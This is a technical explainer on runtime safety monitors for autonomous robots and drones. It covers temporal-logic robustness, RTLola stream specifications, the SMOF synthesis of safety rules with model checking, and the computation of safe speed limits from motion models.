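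A robustness of −0.1 means that the robot is 0.1 m inside the 0.8 m trigger distance set by the margin calculation, so it has entered the warning states and must brake. The invariant that the robot never touches a person still holds, with 0.7 m to spare. This robustness value is urgent at 1.0 m/s, where the robot needs nearly all of that 0.7 m to react and stop, but almost harmless at 0.3 m/s, where it needs only about 0.2 m.

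The robustness value also depends on the units. The robot's earlier rule required a distance of at least 0.8 m or a speed of at most 0.3 m/s. "Or" takes the larger value, so at 0.7 m and 0.5 m/s the robustness is the larger of −0.1 and −0.2, which is −0.1. If distance is measured in centimetres, it becomes the larger of −10 and −0.2, which is −0.2. The rule is violated either way, but the value now comes from the speed condition instead of the distance condition. Comparing such values requires scaling the quantities first, for instance by dividing each by its limit.

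Robustness is more informative when the units match. Bartocci and colleagues state that if a signal satisfies a formula with robustness 0.1, every signal that differs from it by less than 0.1 at each moment is guaranteed to satisfy the formula too. They also suggest using a fall in robustness as a warning that a violation may be near.

### Rules that need a running average

A motor can draw a high current for a few seconds but overheats if the average stays high. Suppose the limit is an average of 12 amperes over ten seconds. Plain temporal logic can't state this rule, because its basic statements describe single moments and it has no way to add up readings from different moments. An author could write G ¬average_too_high, but another program would have to compute the average, and a reviewer reading the formula would see neither the 12 amperes nor the ten seconds.

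In a *stream language*, the author can write the calculation into the specification. RTLola is one such language. Its input streams carry sensor readings, its output streams carry values computed from other streams, and its triggers send a message when a condition becomes true. The motor rule takes three lines:

```
input current: Float64
output avg_current @1Hz := current.aggregate(over: 10s, using: avg).defaults(to: 99.0)
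trigger avg_current > 12.0 "Motor may overheat"
```

Every second, the monitor averages the readings from the last ten seconds and compares the result with the limit. If no reading has arrived in that time, it uses a default of 99 amperes rather than 0, so that a failed sensor sets off the trigger instead of looking like a cool motor.

The monitor can compute a ten-second average in fixed memory. Even if the sensor delivers 1,000 readings per second, the monitor can keep one sum and one count for each of the ten seconds, combine them to get the average, and drop the oldest pair as each new second begins. *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* (Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works for any calculation that the monitor can carry out on separate parts of the data and then combine. A median cannot be calculated this way, so the monitor would have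 to store every reading in the window, and there is no limit on how many may arrive. The paper recommends leaving such functions to log analysis after a flight.

RTLola's tools also check the specification before it runs. They work out the order in which to compute the streams and reject definitions that make no sense, such as a stream defined as its own negation. If two sensors deliver readings at different times, the tools reject a rule that adds the readings until the specification's author states what value to use when one is missing.

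NASA's Ogma tool translates FRET requirements into Copilot, another stream language. The person writing the specification fixes how many steps back each stream can refer, so the compiler can reserve exactly that much memory in the C program.

R2U2, a monitor first built for a NASA experimental aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan, takes a different route. It uses mission-time LTL, a version of LTL in which the operators have bounds in whole time steps. One of its rules requires the aircraft to reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

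G(takeoff → F[0,40] altitude ≥ 600).

The requirement is either satisfied or violated within 40 seconds of each command, so the monitor never has to store a command older than that. R2U2 passes its verdicts to a Bayesian network, a model of how likely various faults are given the symptoms, which estimates the health of the aircraft. Engineers can put both the monitor and the network on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, so that monitoring doesn't take computing time from the flight software.

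### Which language suits which rule

Schirmer and colleagues sort monitoring rules into four classes and find that no single language covers them all.

| Class | What the rule needs | Language | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The order of events, or deadlines | LTL or mission-time LTL | Fly to A, then B, then G |
| Statistical | Arithmetic over many readings | RTLola | Stay within 10 m of the planned path over the last 30 seconds |
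| Parametrised | A separate check for each object that turns up during operation | RTLola | Reach every new waypoint within its own time limit |
| Spatial | Distances or connections between places | STREL | Keep an emergency landing site within 1 km |

STREL (Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic) represents places as points in a network and adds operators such as "somewhere within this distance". The network can also be a computer network, so a rule can require, for example, a direct connection between an aircraft's mission software and the ground station.

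Research on autonomous robots mostly uses temporal logic to express required properties. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers published between 2007 and 2024, of which 90 expressed these properties in temporal logic and another 21 in probabilistic versions of it. But most of the papers verify a model of the robot before it operates. Model checking appears in 130 papers, and runtime verification, the field these monitors belong to, appears in only 24, although its share has grown since 2013.

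These counts probably understate the work on monitors. Azaiez and colleagues could not directly search the database of Springer, which publishes the proceedings of the main conference on runtime verification. Their search terms also included model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving, so they caution against comparing these three with methods that weren't among the terms. The survey has no separate category for stream languages. It shows that temporal logic is the common language of the field, but it therefore provides little evidence about which language works best in a monitor.

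### From aviation documents to monitors

An engineer writing a monitor for an aircraft starts with a large set of existing safety documents, and Schirmer shows how these lead to particular rules. The standards for developing and assessing conventional aircraft distinguish three levels: an item (a single piece of hardware or software), a system of related items, and the whole aircraft. Engineers must be able to trace every requirement up and down these levels. For autonomous aircraft, Schirmer adds the mission and the operation.

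| Level | What the monitor checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One sensor or actuator | The laser scanner delivers a valid measurement every second |
| System | Several related items | Camera and laser data arrive at most 100 milliseconds apart |
| Aircraft | The combined effect of several systems | The altimeter shows a climb within a second of the command |
| Mission | Progress towards the goal | The battery can still take the aircraft to its destination |
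| Operation | The limits of the permitted flight | The aircraft stays inside its permitted area |

The operation level comes from a European approach to medium-risk drones. The authority assesses the whole operation, so an unreliable drone may fly if a crash would not hurt anyone. This holds only while the drone stays where the assessment assumed it would be, so a monitor has to check the boundary. The assessment method divides the permitted area into an inner part and a surrounding buffer. Leaving the inner part triggers a contingency procedure, and leaving the buffer triggers an emergency procedure. In the terms used for the ground robot, the buffer contains the warning states.

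In another standard, ASTM F3269-21, the monitor checks the inputs and outputs of a function too complex to certify, such as a neural network, and switches to a simpler recovery function when it detects unsafe behaviour. Schirmer and colleagues note that the standards specify what a monitor must achieve but not how to implement it. The levels help an author see where rules are missing, for example when a specification has twenty rules about sensors and none about the permitted area. But the table can't show that a hazard is missing within a level.

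### Temporal behaviour trees

Robot developers often program a task as a *behaviour tree*, whose branches define how the parts of the task fit together and whose leaves are actions. To land on a ship, for example, a drone might move to a position behind the ship, hold it, fly above the deck and descend. A *temporal behaviour tree* keeps this structure but puts a formula at each leaf that defines success for that part. Developers can thus build the specification from an existing plan.

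The most important branch is the sequence. A trace satisfies a sequence of two parts if the trace up to some point satisfies the first part and the rest satisfies the second. Other branches allow alternatives, require several conditions at once, set a time limit or repeat a part. These branches can express some rules that STL can't, such as "p is true at every second step".

To find the robustness of a sequence, a program tries every cut, takes the lower robustness of the two parts each time, and keeps the highest result. The chosen cuts also show which phase of the task went wrong. Schirmer applied this to eight simulated ship landings, each about two minutes long with more than 20,000 log entries. The tree allowed four ways of approaching the ship. In six landings, the descent was the weakest phase. In the other two, the drone was supposed to approach at an oblique angle, but its flight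 matched a different approach better, so the program reported a violation. Schirmer found that the controller hadn't turned the drone far enough from the ship's heading.

He would have taken longer to get to the heading if the program had reported only "violated". But the program checked only some of the log entries to save time. Schirmer proves that, under certain conditions, a positive result from such a check also holds for the full log. A negative result may be a false alarm and needs a closer look.

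The method works on finished logs. During a flight, a monitor can't always detect when one phase gives way to the next, and it might later have to revise where it placed the boundary. Schirmer suggests that the controller could report the active phase to the monitor. This would solve the problem but make the monitor somewhat less independent, because it would apply the wrong formula if the controller reported the wrong phase.

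### What the flight experiments showed

In one flight experiment, a six-rotor drone flew over a landing site where mannequins stood. A neural network searched the camera images for people and drew a box around each detection. An RTLola monitor then checked whether the drone's laser scanner had detected an object inside the box within the last 200 milliseconds. If not, the system discarded the detection as a false alarm.

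The monitor ran on the drone's on-board computer during the flight. It confirmed two real detections in one scene and rejected a false one in another. This shows that a stream language can combine data from sensors with different rates on a real aircraft. Schirmer presents these scenes as illustrations and refers to a separate paper for the measurements.

The rule checks only the boxes that the network has drawn, so it can't reveal a person the network has missed. It could also discard a real person, because it requires the object to lie entirely inside the box, and two people standing close together might appear to the scanner as one object wider than either box. For a drone about to land, discarding a real person would be worse than a false alarm. The rule for converting laser positions into camera positions works only within a certain range of altitudes.

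Other flights tested rules about the drone's position, including one that ran on an FPGA aboard DLR's unmanned aircraft superARTIS. These rules are closer to what monitors traditionally do, because they compare a measured position with a fixed boundary or a planned path. Ending a flight with a deliberate crash or a parachute is expensive, so the researchers tested flight termination in simulation.

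### Formulas that specialists misread

Many engineers have never learned temporal logic, and even specialists make mistakes with it. The 2023 paper by Schirmer and colleagues translates "an emergency landing site within one kilometre" into a formula with a limit of 200 metres instead of 1,000. The paper's formula for flying to A, then B, then G doesn't require the aircraft to reach G. The thesis corrects both errors. Schirmer also had to revise the definition of a time limit in temporal behaviour trees, because the original accepted some traces that missed their deadlines.

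Schirmer and colleagues reply that writing the program by hand is worse. They compare a short RTLola rule with a handwritten program for the same requirement: after a command to climb, the altitude must rise over three consecutive readings within a second. The program takes about 40 lines and needs a timer running alongside it. It also has a bug that they don't mention. It overwrites its record of the climb at each new reading, so it reports a violation if the aircraft climbs as required and then levels off before the second is over.

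The comparison is a single example and wasn't tested with readers, so it doesn't establish that engineers read formulas more reliably than code. A stronger argument for formal specifications is that tools can analyse them. Schirmer reports that a program for proving properties of stream specifications found critical, previously unnoticed errors in existing aviation specifications. Those errors also show that a rule can be wrong even when it is written in a formal language.

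### Violations between samples

A monitor that takes ten readings per second does not measure what happens between them. If the robot drives at 1.0 m/s and a person walks at up to 1.6 m/s, the distance between them can change by up to 0.26 m from one reading to the next. The distance could fall below 0.8 m and rise again between readings, and the log would not show it.

Robustness can rule this out. Every moment lies within 0.05 seconds of a reading, so the true distance differs from the nearest reading by at most 2.6 × 0.05 = 0.13 m. If the log satisfies the rule with a robustness of more than 0.13 m, the true distance also stayed above 0.8 m throughout. A running monitor can't wait for the next reading before it brakes, so the robot's reaction time in the margin calculation included the wait for a reading.

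A monitor can calculate how far a quantity might move between readings only if the quantity changes at a limited rate. A switch can open and close between two readings, so the monitor needs either a circuit that records the change or a language such as RTLola that can process each event as it arrives. The measured distance to the nearest person may also drop from 5 m to 0.5 m at once when someone steps out of a doorway, which a calculation based on walking speed would not predict.

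### Verdicts that come too late

The take-off rule for the NASA aircraft has the same drawback as the one-second limit for the slowing robot. A monitor that follows the formula alone reports a violation only when the time limit expires, which for take-off is after 40 seconds. By then the aircraft may have run out of runway.

A monitor can reach a verdict earlier if it uses what is known about the aircraft. An aircraft that climbs at no more than 25 feet per second (an invented figure) needs at least 24 seconds to reach 600 feet. If it is still on the ground 17 seconds after the command, it can no longer meet the requirement, and the monitor can report this immediately. The formula doesn't contain the climb rate, so whoever writes the specification has to add a rule for it. Schirmer's geofence rules similarly calculate how much time remains before the drone could cross the boundary.

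Another option is to add a second, stricter threshold. One of Schirmer's examples sets off the trigger when the altitude exceeds 200 metres or its two-second average exceeds 180 metres. The average gives early warning of a steady climb but lags behind a sudden one, so the rule still needs the 200-metre check.

### Fixed cycles and open missions

LTL or MTL can usually express the fixed cycle of a press or a plant easily, but each step still needs a deadline. Without one, the formula G(descending → (guard_closed U at_top)) stays undecided for as long as the press is stopped halfway with its guard closed.

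An autonomous robot has no fixed cycle, but temporal logic can still express rules that apply whatever the robot decides, such as keeping its distance or staying out of a zone. But a formula treats all its basic statements as equally certain, whether they come from a guard switch or from perception software that may be wrong about whether a person is near.

The number of checks can also change while the system runs. A robot in a corridor may have to track its distance to each person separately, and RTLola can start a check when someone appears and end it when they leave. The memory needed is then fixed only if the specification sets a maximum, say twenty people. The specification must also state what happens when a twenty-first person arrives. Ignoring that person would leave them unprotected, so the safe choice is to treat a full list as a trigger condition.

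## Choosing interventions and synthesising safety rules

A temporal logic formula or an RTLola trigger specifies only when a monitor must act, so the person writing the specification still has to pair each trigger condition with an intervention. Together, the interventions must keep the machine out of its catastrophic states and still let it work.

### When cutting the power is the wrong response

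Stopping is the right response to nearly every hazard on a press, but a robot that loses power while pinning someone against a wall keeps them trapped. Masson cites a 2010 study by Malm and colleagues, who found that in most accidents between people and robots, a person was crushed against an object.

A power cut can stop a robot from doing its job even when it causes no harm. After an irreversible power cut, the Sterela runway robot has to wait for its operator to fetch it. The robot also has to pass its light sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above each lamp, so a monitor that stopped it near every obstacle would prevent it from measuring anything.

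Some designers have therefore given their monitors more interventions to choose from. Masson describes a helicopter project that computed a library of emergency trajectories in advance. The component that flies these trajectories needs certification, but the route planner doesn't. In another project, the monitor triggers a soft stop first, then a hard stop if the vehicle hasn't reached a safe state. The main controller carries out the soft stop, so the soft stop is unavailable when that controller has failed.

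Each additional intervention gives the author more combinations to consider. LAAS-CNRS developed SMOF, the Safety MOnitoring Framework, to search these combinations systematically. The author describes the machine and the available interventions, and SMOF searches for rules that satisfy the requirements.

### Describing the machine

SMOF deals with one invariant at a time, which keeps each model small enough for a person to check. The runway robot's speed limit is the simplest case.

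The author first divides the measured speed into ranges: 0 for speeds below the margin, 1 for speeds within it, and 2 for speeds at or above the maximum. A state of the model consists of one such value for each variable. In a SMOF model, the machine can go from any state to any other unless the author rules it out. Here the author declares the speed "continuous", which means its value can change by at most one range per step, so it can't jump from 0 to 2.

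Next, the author specifies which states are catastrophic. The program then finds the warning states, which in SMOF are all the states from which the machine could reach a catastrophic state in one step.

An intervention's effect is to remove some of the transitions that the machine could otherwise make. An intervention may also have preconditions. A *static precondition* concerns the current state. For example, a device that stops an arm from extending is useless if the arm is already extended. A *sequential precondition* concerns the previous state. Brakes need time to work, so they can keep the robot below its maximum speed only if the monitor applies them as soon as the speed enters the margin.

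For the speed limit, the author writes just three lines:

```
VAR v : Continuity(0, 2, 0);
DEFINE cata := v=2;
VAR brake : Interv(TRUE, v=0, next(v)!=v+1);
```

The first line declares a speed that runs from 0 to 2 and starts at 0. The second defines a speed of 2 as catastrophic. The third describes the brakes, which have no static precondition (`TRUE`), require the speed to have been in range 0 one step earlier, and keep the speed from rising to the next range. SMOF finds one warning state and one strategy, which is to brake whenever the speed is within the margin.

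### Safety and permissiveness in branching-time logic

The program also needs a precise definition of a good strategy. SMOF uses computation tree logic (CTL) for this, which describes all the futures that branch from a state. Each CTL operator has two letters. The first is A for "on every path" or E for "on at least one path". The second is G, F or X, with the same meaning as in linear temporal logic.

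| Requirement | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | AG ¬cata | On every path, the system never enters a catastrophic state |
| Simple permissiveness | EF s | From the starting state, the system can reach s |
| Universal permissiveness | AG EF s | Wherever the system has got to, it can still reach s |

SMOF generates the two permissiveness formulas for every non-catastrophic state s and requires both by default.

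Linear temporal logic (LTL) can't express universal permissiveness, because each LTL formula describes single traces. The LTL formula G F fast requires the robot to drive fast again and again. The CTL formula AG EF fast requires only that the robot always remain able to drive fast, so a robot that never moves but always could drive fast satisfies it.

### Searching for a strategy

A candidate strategy assigns each warning state any combination of interventions, including none. With two interventions, each warning state has four options, so there are 64 candidate strategies for three warning states and more than four billion for sixteen.

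SMOF uses a *branch-and-bound* search to avoid trying every strategy. It builds a strategy one warning state at a time and abandons a partial strategy as soon as it can show that no way of completing it would work. For instance, if a partial strategy makes a required state unreachable from the start, adding more interventions can't make it reachable again, because interventions only remove transitions. The program calls the model checker NuSMV to run such checks and to confirm that a finished strategy satisfies the formulas.

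The search has three variants. The first lists every satisfactory strategy. The second returns every *minimal* strategy, meaning one that would become unsafe if any intervention were removed, along with some others. If either of these variants finds nothing, no satisfactory strategy exists for that model. The third is much faster but may miss solutions, so a strategy may exist even when it finds none. Masson found it especially unreliable when interventions have sequential preconditions.

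### The arm and the moving platform

The SAPHARI project's factory robot, made by Kuka, carries boxes with an arm mounted on a mobile platform. The arm must not be extended while the platform moves at or above a set speed. Dividing the speed into three ranges and the arm's position into two gives six states.

| | Speed below the margin | Speed within the margin | Speed at or above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
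| Arm folded | Safe | Warning | Warning |
| Arm extended | Safe | Warning | Catastrophic |

If the arm is folded and the platform's speed is within the margin, the system is in a warning state because the platform could speed up and the arm could extend in the same step.

Suppose the monitor can only brake. To be safe, it must brake whenever the speed enters the margin, whatever the arm is doing. If it left the brakes off while the arm was folded, the platform could exceed the limit. If the arm then extended, braking would be too late to prevent the violation.

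This strategy satisfies AG ¬cata, but it also prevents the platform from ever exceeding the limit with its arm folded. That state isn't catastrophic, so SMOF requires it to remain reachable and rejects the strategy. The program reports only that no solution exists.

The engineers then added a second intervention, which blocks the arm from extending. It works only if the arm is still folded. With both interventions available, SMOF finds a single strategy:

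- If the arm is folded and the speed is within the margin or above it, block the arm.
- If the arm is extended and the speed is within the margin, brake.

The monitor must block the arm within the margin as well as above the limit. If the arm could extend when the speed was already well into the margin, the monitor would start to brake too late. Under the strategy that SMOF found, a platform with its arm extended can enter the margin only from a lower speed, when the brakes still have time to work.

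An experienced engineer could have written these two rules by hand. The formal search adds evidence that they are sufficient, and it would have shown that the tempting version blocks the arm too late. But the second intervention costs money because it requires a reliable actuator or reliable software. If the robot never needs to exceed the limit, the rejected strategy would have been good enough.

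### Results on the Kuka and Sterela robots

The hazard analysis of the Kuka robot led to 13 safety invariants, of which the monitor could handle 7. The table shows Masson's reported results for two of these and for the Sterela robot's four invariants.

| Invariant | Interventions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kuka: arm not extended at high speed | Brake | Safe, but not permissive |
| | Brake, block the arm | One strategy |
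| Kuka: gripped box not tilted too far | Brake the arm's rotation | No safe strategy |
| | Brake the rotation, lock the gripper | One strategy |
| Sterela: speed below the maximum | Brake | One strategy |
| Sterela: no movement without a communication link | Full stop | One strategy |
| Sterela: no entry to a prohibited zone | Full stop | Safe, but only simply permissive |
| Sterela: no collision (one obstacle, 16 warning states) | Full stop | Safe, but not permissive |
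| | Full stop, restrict right turns | One strategy |
| Sterela: no collision (several obstacles, 94 warning states) | Full stop, restrict right turns | Search found nothing; a handwritten strategy passed |

LAAS-CNRS also used SMOF on a robot from the company Kuhn that feeds livestock, but its project summary gives no results for it.

The gripped box is the only case in which no safe strategy existed at first. The boxes are open at the top, so tilting one can spill its contents. The monitor could stop the arm from rotating, but it couldn't stop the robot from picking up a box with its gripper already tilted. One solution was to weaken the invariant so that it applied only outside the storage area, where the industrial partner thought parts would fall from too low a height to be very dangerous. The other was to let the monitor lock the gripper, which kept the original invariant but again required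 a new device. The resulting rules stop the rotation when the robot holds a box and lock the gripper when the arm is tilted.

Simple permissiveness, the weaker form, allows a rule that leaves the robot stuck, as the prohibited zone shows. The monitor stops the robot when it gets close to the boundary. The robot is still close after it stops, so the trigger condition stays true and the robot cannot leave on its own. In practice, someone has to move it away and restart it. Masson considers this reasonable, since a robot that gets so close has probably malfunctioned.

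### Lamps as obstacles

Avoiding collisions was the hardest problem because the runway robot works in warning states. To measure a lamp, it must move while an obstacle is close enough to hit in one step.

The robot's two original laser scanners could detect an obstacle but couldn't distinguish a lamp, which fits under the sensor arm, from a person, who doesn't. Sterela therefore added a third scanner to its design, mounted on the arm. *Synthesis of safety rules for active monitoring* (Masson, Guiochet and colleagues, 2017) presents the project as an example of how safety can affect a robot's development.

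With the new scanner but only a full stop available, the robot would have stopped at the first lamp and stayed there. After several rounds of discussion, the engineers added an intervention that prevents the robot from steering further to the right, towards the lamps. SMOF then produced a strategy, which Masson simplified by hand:

- If a high obstacle is close, stop.
- If the robot is moving and a low obstacle is near the sensor arm, prevent it from moving closer on that side.

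The second rule is active almost all the time while the robot measures lamps. It guides the robot's normal work, whereas a power cut would interrupt that work.

It also depends on the assumption that obstacles up to about 20 centimetres high don't move. Without that assumption, Masson notes, no safe strategy would let the robot pass so close to them. The assumption holds for a lamp, but not for a hedgehog or a person who has fallen and is trying to get up.

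This first model had a single obstacle at a single point, so it couldn't represent a wall or two people. Masson replaced the obstacle with five zones around the robot, each either empty or occupied. This raised the number of warning states from 16 to 94, which with two interventions gives about 4 × 10⁵⁶ candidate strategies. The search for all minimal strategies didn't finish in a realistic time, and the fast variant returned nothing after four minutes.

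Masson then adapted the rules from the simpler model by hand, and the model checker NuSMV showed that they were safe and universally permissive. Checking one strategy is a far smaller task than searching for one, so engineers who can guess good rules can still have them checked on models too large for synthesis.

### Rules that conflict

Safety rules synthesised separately for each invariant may conflict when combined. Masson gives the example of a self-driving car with one rule to brake when it gets too close to the car in front and another to speed up when the car behind gets too close. Each rule is sensible on its own, but in dense traffic both conditions can be true at once.

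SMOF therefore merges the separate models into one and checks the merged model again. Two models may divide the same quantity differently. For example, the Sterela speed model has three speed ranges, while the collision model only distinguishes "stopped" from "moving". The merged model uses four values (stopped, moving below the margin, within the margin, and at or above the maximum), and each original value corresponds to one or more of these. When any rule triggers an intervention, the intervention's effect applies throughout the merged model.

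For every pair of interventions i and j that must not occur together, the model checker tests

AG ¬(i ∧ j),

which means that on no path are both active at the same time. The thesis prints this formula with the "not" applied only to i, which would require j to be active permanently.

NuSMV easily finds obvious contradictions, such as rules that both raise and lower the same variable. The model may not include less obvious conflicts, so the author has to list the forbidden pairs of interventions. Two interventions may also need to occur together. If a person is in front of the runway robot while a lamp is beside it, the robot must both stop and avoid turning right, because the lamp may be closer than the robot's braking distance.

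The merged model also needs a new check for permissiveness, since a rule for one invariant may block states that another model needs. The rules for the Sterela robot's four invariants passed these checks, but they use only a few interventions, nearly all of which slow or stop the robot. Conflicts are more likely on a machine whose monitor can also accelerate, steer or release a load.

### When the search finds nothing

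When the answer is "no solution", the engineer still has to work out what to change. The sensors may be too coarse, the interventions too weak or too blunt, or the requirements too strict. Masson's thesis adds three aids for this situation.

The first diagnoses strategies that are safe but not permissive. It checks the permissiveness formula separately for each state and lists the states for which it fails. It then looks for the interventions responsible by checking which combinations of warning state and intervention leave the system unable to reach each of those states. Because the lists can be very long, the solver Z3 merges them into shorter conditions.

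For the Kuka arm with brakes only, the diagnosis shows that there is no path from "speed within the margin, brakes on" to "speed above the limit, arm folded". An engineer can see at once that the robot doesn't need that state. For the runway robot with only a full stop, it shows that the robot can never move with a lamp under its sensor arm. Doing so is the robot's whole job, so the strategy is unacceptable. SMOF had given the same answer for both robots.

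The second aid lets the author replace the general requirement with a list of functions the robot needs. For the Kuka robot, Masson lists four: moving at cruising speed, moving slowly or stopping, extending the arm, and folding it. The program then requires AG EF f for each function f instead of for every state. SMOF now also accepts the strategy that only brakes, so the manufacturer could leave out the device that blocks the arm. An advantage of this strategy is that the monitor never interferes with the arm, and the robot can keep handling objects after braking.

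The author can also relax the permissiveness requirement for one function and keep it for the others. For example, near the prohibited zone, the runway robot may lose the ability to move again after a full stop, but it must always be able to stop. This is more informative than switching every state to simple permissiveness because the specification identifies which function an intervention can end.

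Listing "cruising speed" and "arm extended" as separate functions doesn't require the robot to be able to do both at once. If its work includes handling objects while driving, the author has to list that combination as a function too.

The third aid suggests new interventions. It starts with imaginary interventions that remove only the transitions into catastrophic states, which Masson calls "magical". For the Kuka arm, the magical intervention would prevent the speed from being above the limit while the arm is extended at the next step, but allow either condition alone. An intervention that controls both variables this precisely would be hard to build and to trust, so the method splits it into simpler ones that each affect one variable, such as "the speed does not increase" and "the arm does not extend". The engineer removes those that cannot be built and adds the sequential preconditions.

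For the Kuka arm, this method led to the same arm-blocking device that the engineers had thought of. For the gripped box, Masson started with no interventions and obtained four candidates, from which SMOF built eight strategies. After she added the preconditions, two strategies remained. One was the known solution of stopping the rotation and locking the gripper. The other was to open the gripper when a held box tilts into the margin, which satisfies the invariant only because the robot drops the box and so no longer holds it. If the rules also included a separate invariant against dropping boxes, it would reveal the conflict.

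Masson implemented the diagnosis and the choice of functions in software. She worked through the suggested interventions by hand on examples whose answers she already knew, so these examples show that the method can recover a known solution. It is still unknown whether the method would help with an unfamiliar robot.

### Synthesis as a game

Another way to find rules is to treat the problem as a game. Könighofer (2024), in *Reactive Synthesis*, describes synthesis as a game between a system and its environment. Here the monitor chooses interventions, while an adversary chooses what the robot and its surroundings do next and tries to cause an accident.

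A program can solve a simple game of this kind by working backwards. It starts with the set of catastrophic states and adds every state from which the adversary can move the system into the set whatever the monitor does. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to add. If the system starts outside the final set, the monitor can keep it from reaching a catastrophic state.

In the Kuka example with brakes only, the set initially contains the states where the platform is at high speed with the arm extended. The states where it is at high speed with the arm folded are then added, because the arm may extend and the brakes can't prevent that. The states within the margin are not added, provided that the monitor brakes in time. The monitor must therefore keep the platform's speed below the limit, which is the same braking strategy as before.

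A monitor that never lets the robot move also wins this game, so the program needs a further requirement to ensure that the robot can still do its work. Permissiveness is awkward to add because it concerns what the robot could still do, whereas the outcome of a game depends on the moves the players actually make.

Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Checking and Game theory for Synthesis of Safety Rules*, built and compared two programs, one based on model checking and the other on game theory. Both were intended to ensure safety without unduly restricting the system. LAAS-CNRS kept the model-checking version, which uses NuSMV, and dropped the game version because of its performance. The comparison covers only these two programs, and other groups have continued to use games, notably to build shields, which correct a controller's unsafe commands.

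### Assumptions behind the rules

NuSMV's result applies only to the model, much of which the author builds by hand. The division into ranges matters most. Declaring the speed continuous assumes that it can't cross the whole margin between two readings. Suppose a robot can accelerate at 2 m/s² and its monitor takes ten readings per second (invented figures). Its speed can then rise by 0.2 m/s between readings. If the margin is only 0.1 m/s, the speed could go from below the margin to above the maximum in one step. The model excludes this jump, so NuSMV would still report that the rules are safe.

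For obstacles, the equivalent assumption is that nothing appears beside the robot without first passing through a neighbouring zone. In the five-zone model, Masson had to write such constraints one by one, which she describes as arduous. A missing constraint usually makes the model more pessimistic than reality, so SMOF may find no strategy, while an incorrect constraint can exclude a real danger from the model.

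SMOF also assumes that an intervention always has its declared effect once its preconditions hold. If the floor is wet and the brakes are too weak, the strategy fails even though the proof is correct. To deal with this, Masson proposes giving each intervention a penalty and a probability of success. The program could then prefer a small change of course to an emergency stop, and a strategy could try a gentle but unreliable intervention while keeping a dependable one in reserve.

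She had begun to explore this idea with researchers at KTH in Stockholm. Their planner brings a self-driving vehicle to a safe stopping place, typically outside the traffic lane, by choosing among trajectories computed in advance. If it finds no suitable trajectory, the vehicle slows down, which improves the chances of finding one. If that fails too, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, the only one of these interventions with a guaranteed effect.

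Masson acknowledges that two of her aids would scale poorly to very large models, because the diagnosis checks a long list of formulas one by one and the method for suggesting interventions explores every transition into a catastrophic state. For the interventions, she suggests starting from patterns found in earlier projects instead. LAAS-CNRS's list of SMOF publications runs from 2012 to her thesis. The software is free to download, but LAAS-CNRS describes it as tested on a 2014 version of Ubuntu, so it will probably need updating. The method itself needs only a model checker that supports CTL.

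### What permissiveness adds for autonomous systems

The designers of an automatic machine seldom need a formal notion of permissiveness. They have the complete list of what the machine must do, so they can run a press, for example, through its cycle with the monitor connected and see whether it finishes. It doesn't matter if the monitor makes other states unreachable, because the machine doesn't need them. A stop that requires a manual reset is also acceptable when an operator stands next to the machine.

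Designers can't list in advance everything that a robot that plans its own actions will do. SMOF therefore requires by default that every non-catastrophic state stay reachable, in case the planner needs it, and for this reason LAAS-CNRS considers the approach particularly suitable for autonomous systems. In practice, this requirement is often too strict. Masson's lists of functions provide some of the information about intended behaviour that is available from the start for an automatic machine. They work well if the designers can name the robot's basic abilities, even if they can't predict how it will combine them.

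A permissive monitor can still interrupt a robot too often. AG EF s requires only that a path to s exist, however long it is and however rarely the robot can follow it. A monitor that stopped a delivery robot for every passer-by and then released it would satisfy the formula, although the robot might take hours to cross a square.

The path may also depend on something outside the robot's control. The runway robot's collision rules pass the check because the model allows any high obstacle to move away. But a signboard beside the lamps will never move, so the robot would wait in front of it until the operator arrives. Preventing this would require modelling fixed high obstacles separately and giving the monitor an intervention that lets the robot back away from them.

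Reachability can't express how much work gets done. The requirement that the excavator LUCIE be available for 75% of the day concerns duration, so engineers have to test it in simulation or on the site.

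## Computing safe limits from a model of the system's motion

SMOF divides a robot's speed into a few ranges and applies one rule to each, so a robot that has barely entered the safety margin has to brake just like one that has nearly crossed it. An engineer who has equations of the machine's motion can calculate a separate limit for every combination of speed and distance, so the monitor can wait until an intervention is necessary.

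### States from which the machine can still stop

A car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything, but nothing can stop it in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this example to distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that satisfies the safety invariant, including the car's current state. The *safe set* contains only the states from which the car can keep satisfying the invariant, so it excludes the current state.

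Which states are safe depends on the *fallback*, the behaviour that keeps the machine from harm if its normal controller fails. A car's fallback is to brake until it stops. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. The machine can stay in any of these conditions indefinitely. An engineer can therefore show that a state is safe by showing that the fallback leads from it to such a condition without an accident.

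A car moving at speed v that brakes with constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so its highest safe speed at distance s from a wall is √(2as).

### The speed limit for a robot approaching a person

The robot from the hazard analysis needs the same calculation with three additions: its reaction time t, its sensor error e and the speed w at which the person walks towards it. Solving the earlier formula for the trigger distance for speed instead gives

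v = √(a²t² + w² + 2a(d − e)) − at − w,

where d is the measured distance. With 0.2 s reaction, 1.0 m/s² braking and 0.1 m error, a robot 0.5 m from a standing person can drive at up to

√(0.04 + 0.8) − 0.2 ≈ 0.72 m/s.

At that speed, the robot travels 0.14 m before it brakes and 0.26 m while braking, which leaves 0.1 m for the sensor error. The fixed 0.8 m trigger would already have stopped it. The calculated limit lets the robot move close enough to hand someone a tray and still ensures that it stops in time.

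| Measured distance | Highest safe speed, person standing | Highest safe speed, person walking at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.72 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.49 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| 2.72 m | 2.10 m/s | 1.00 m/s |

The last column shows how much of this freedom comes from assuming the person stands still. If the person might walk, the robot has to be almost stationary at 0.5 m.

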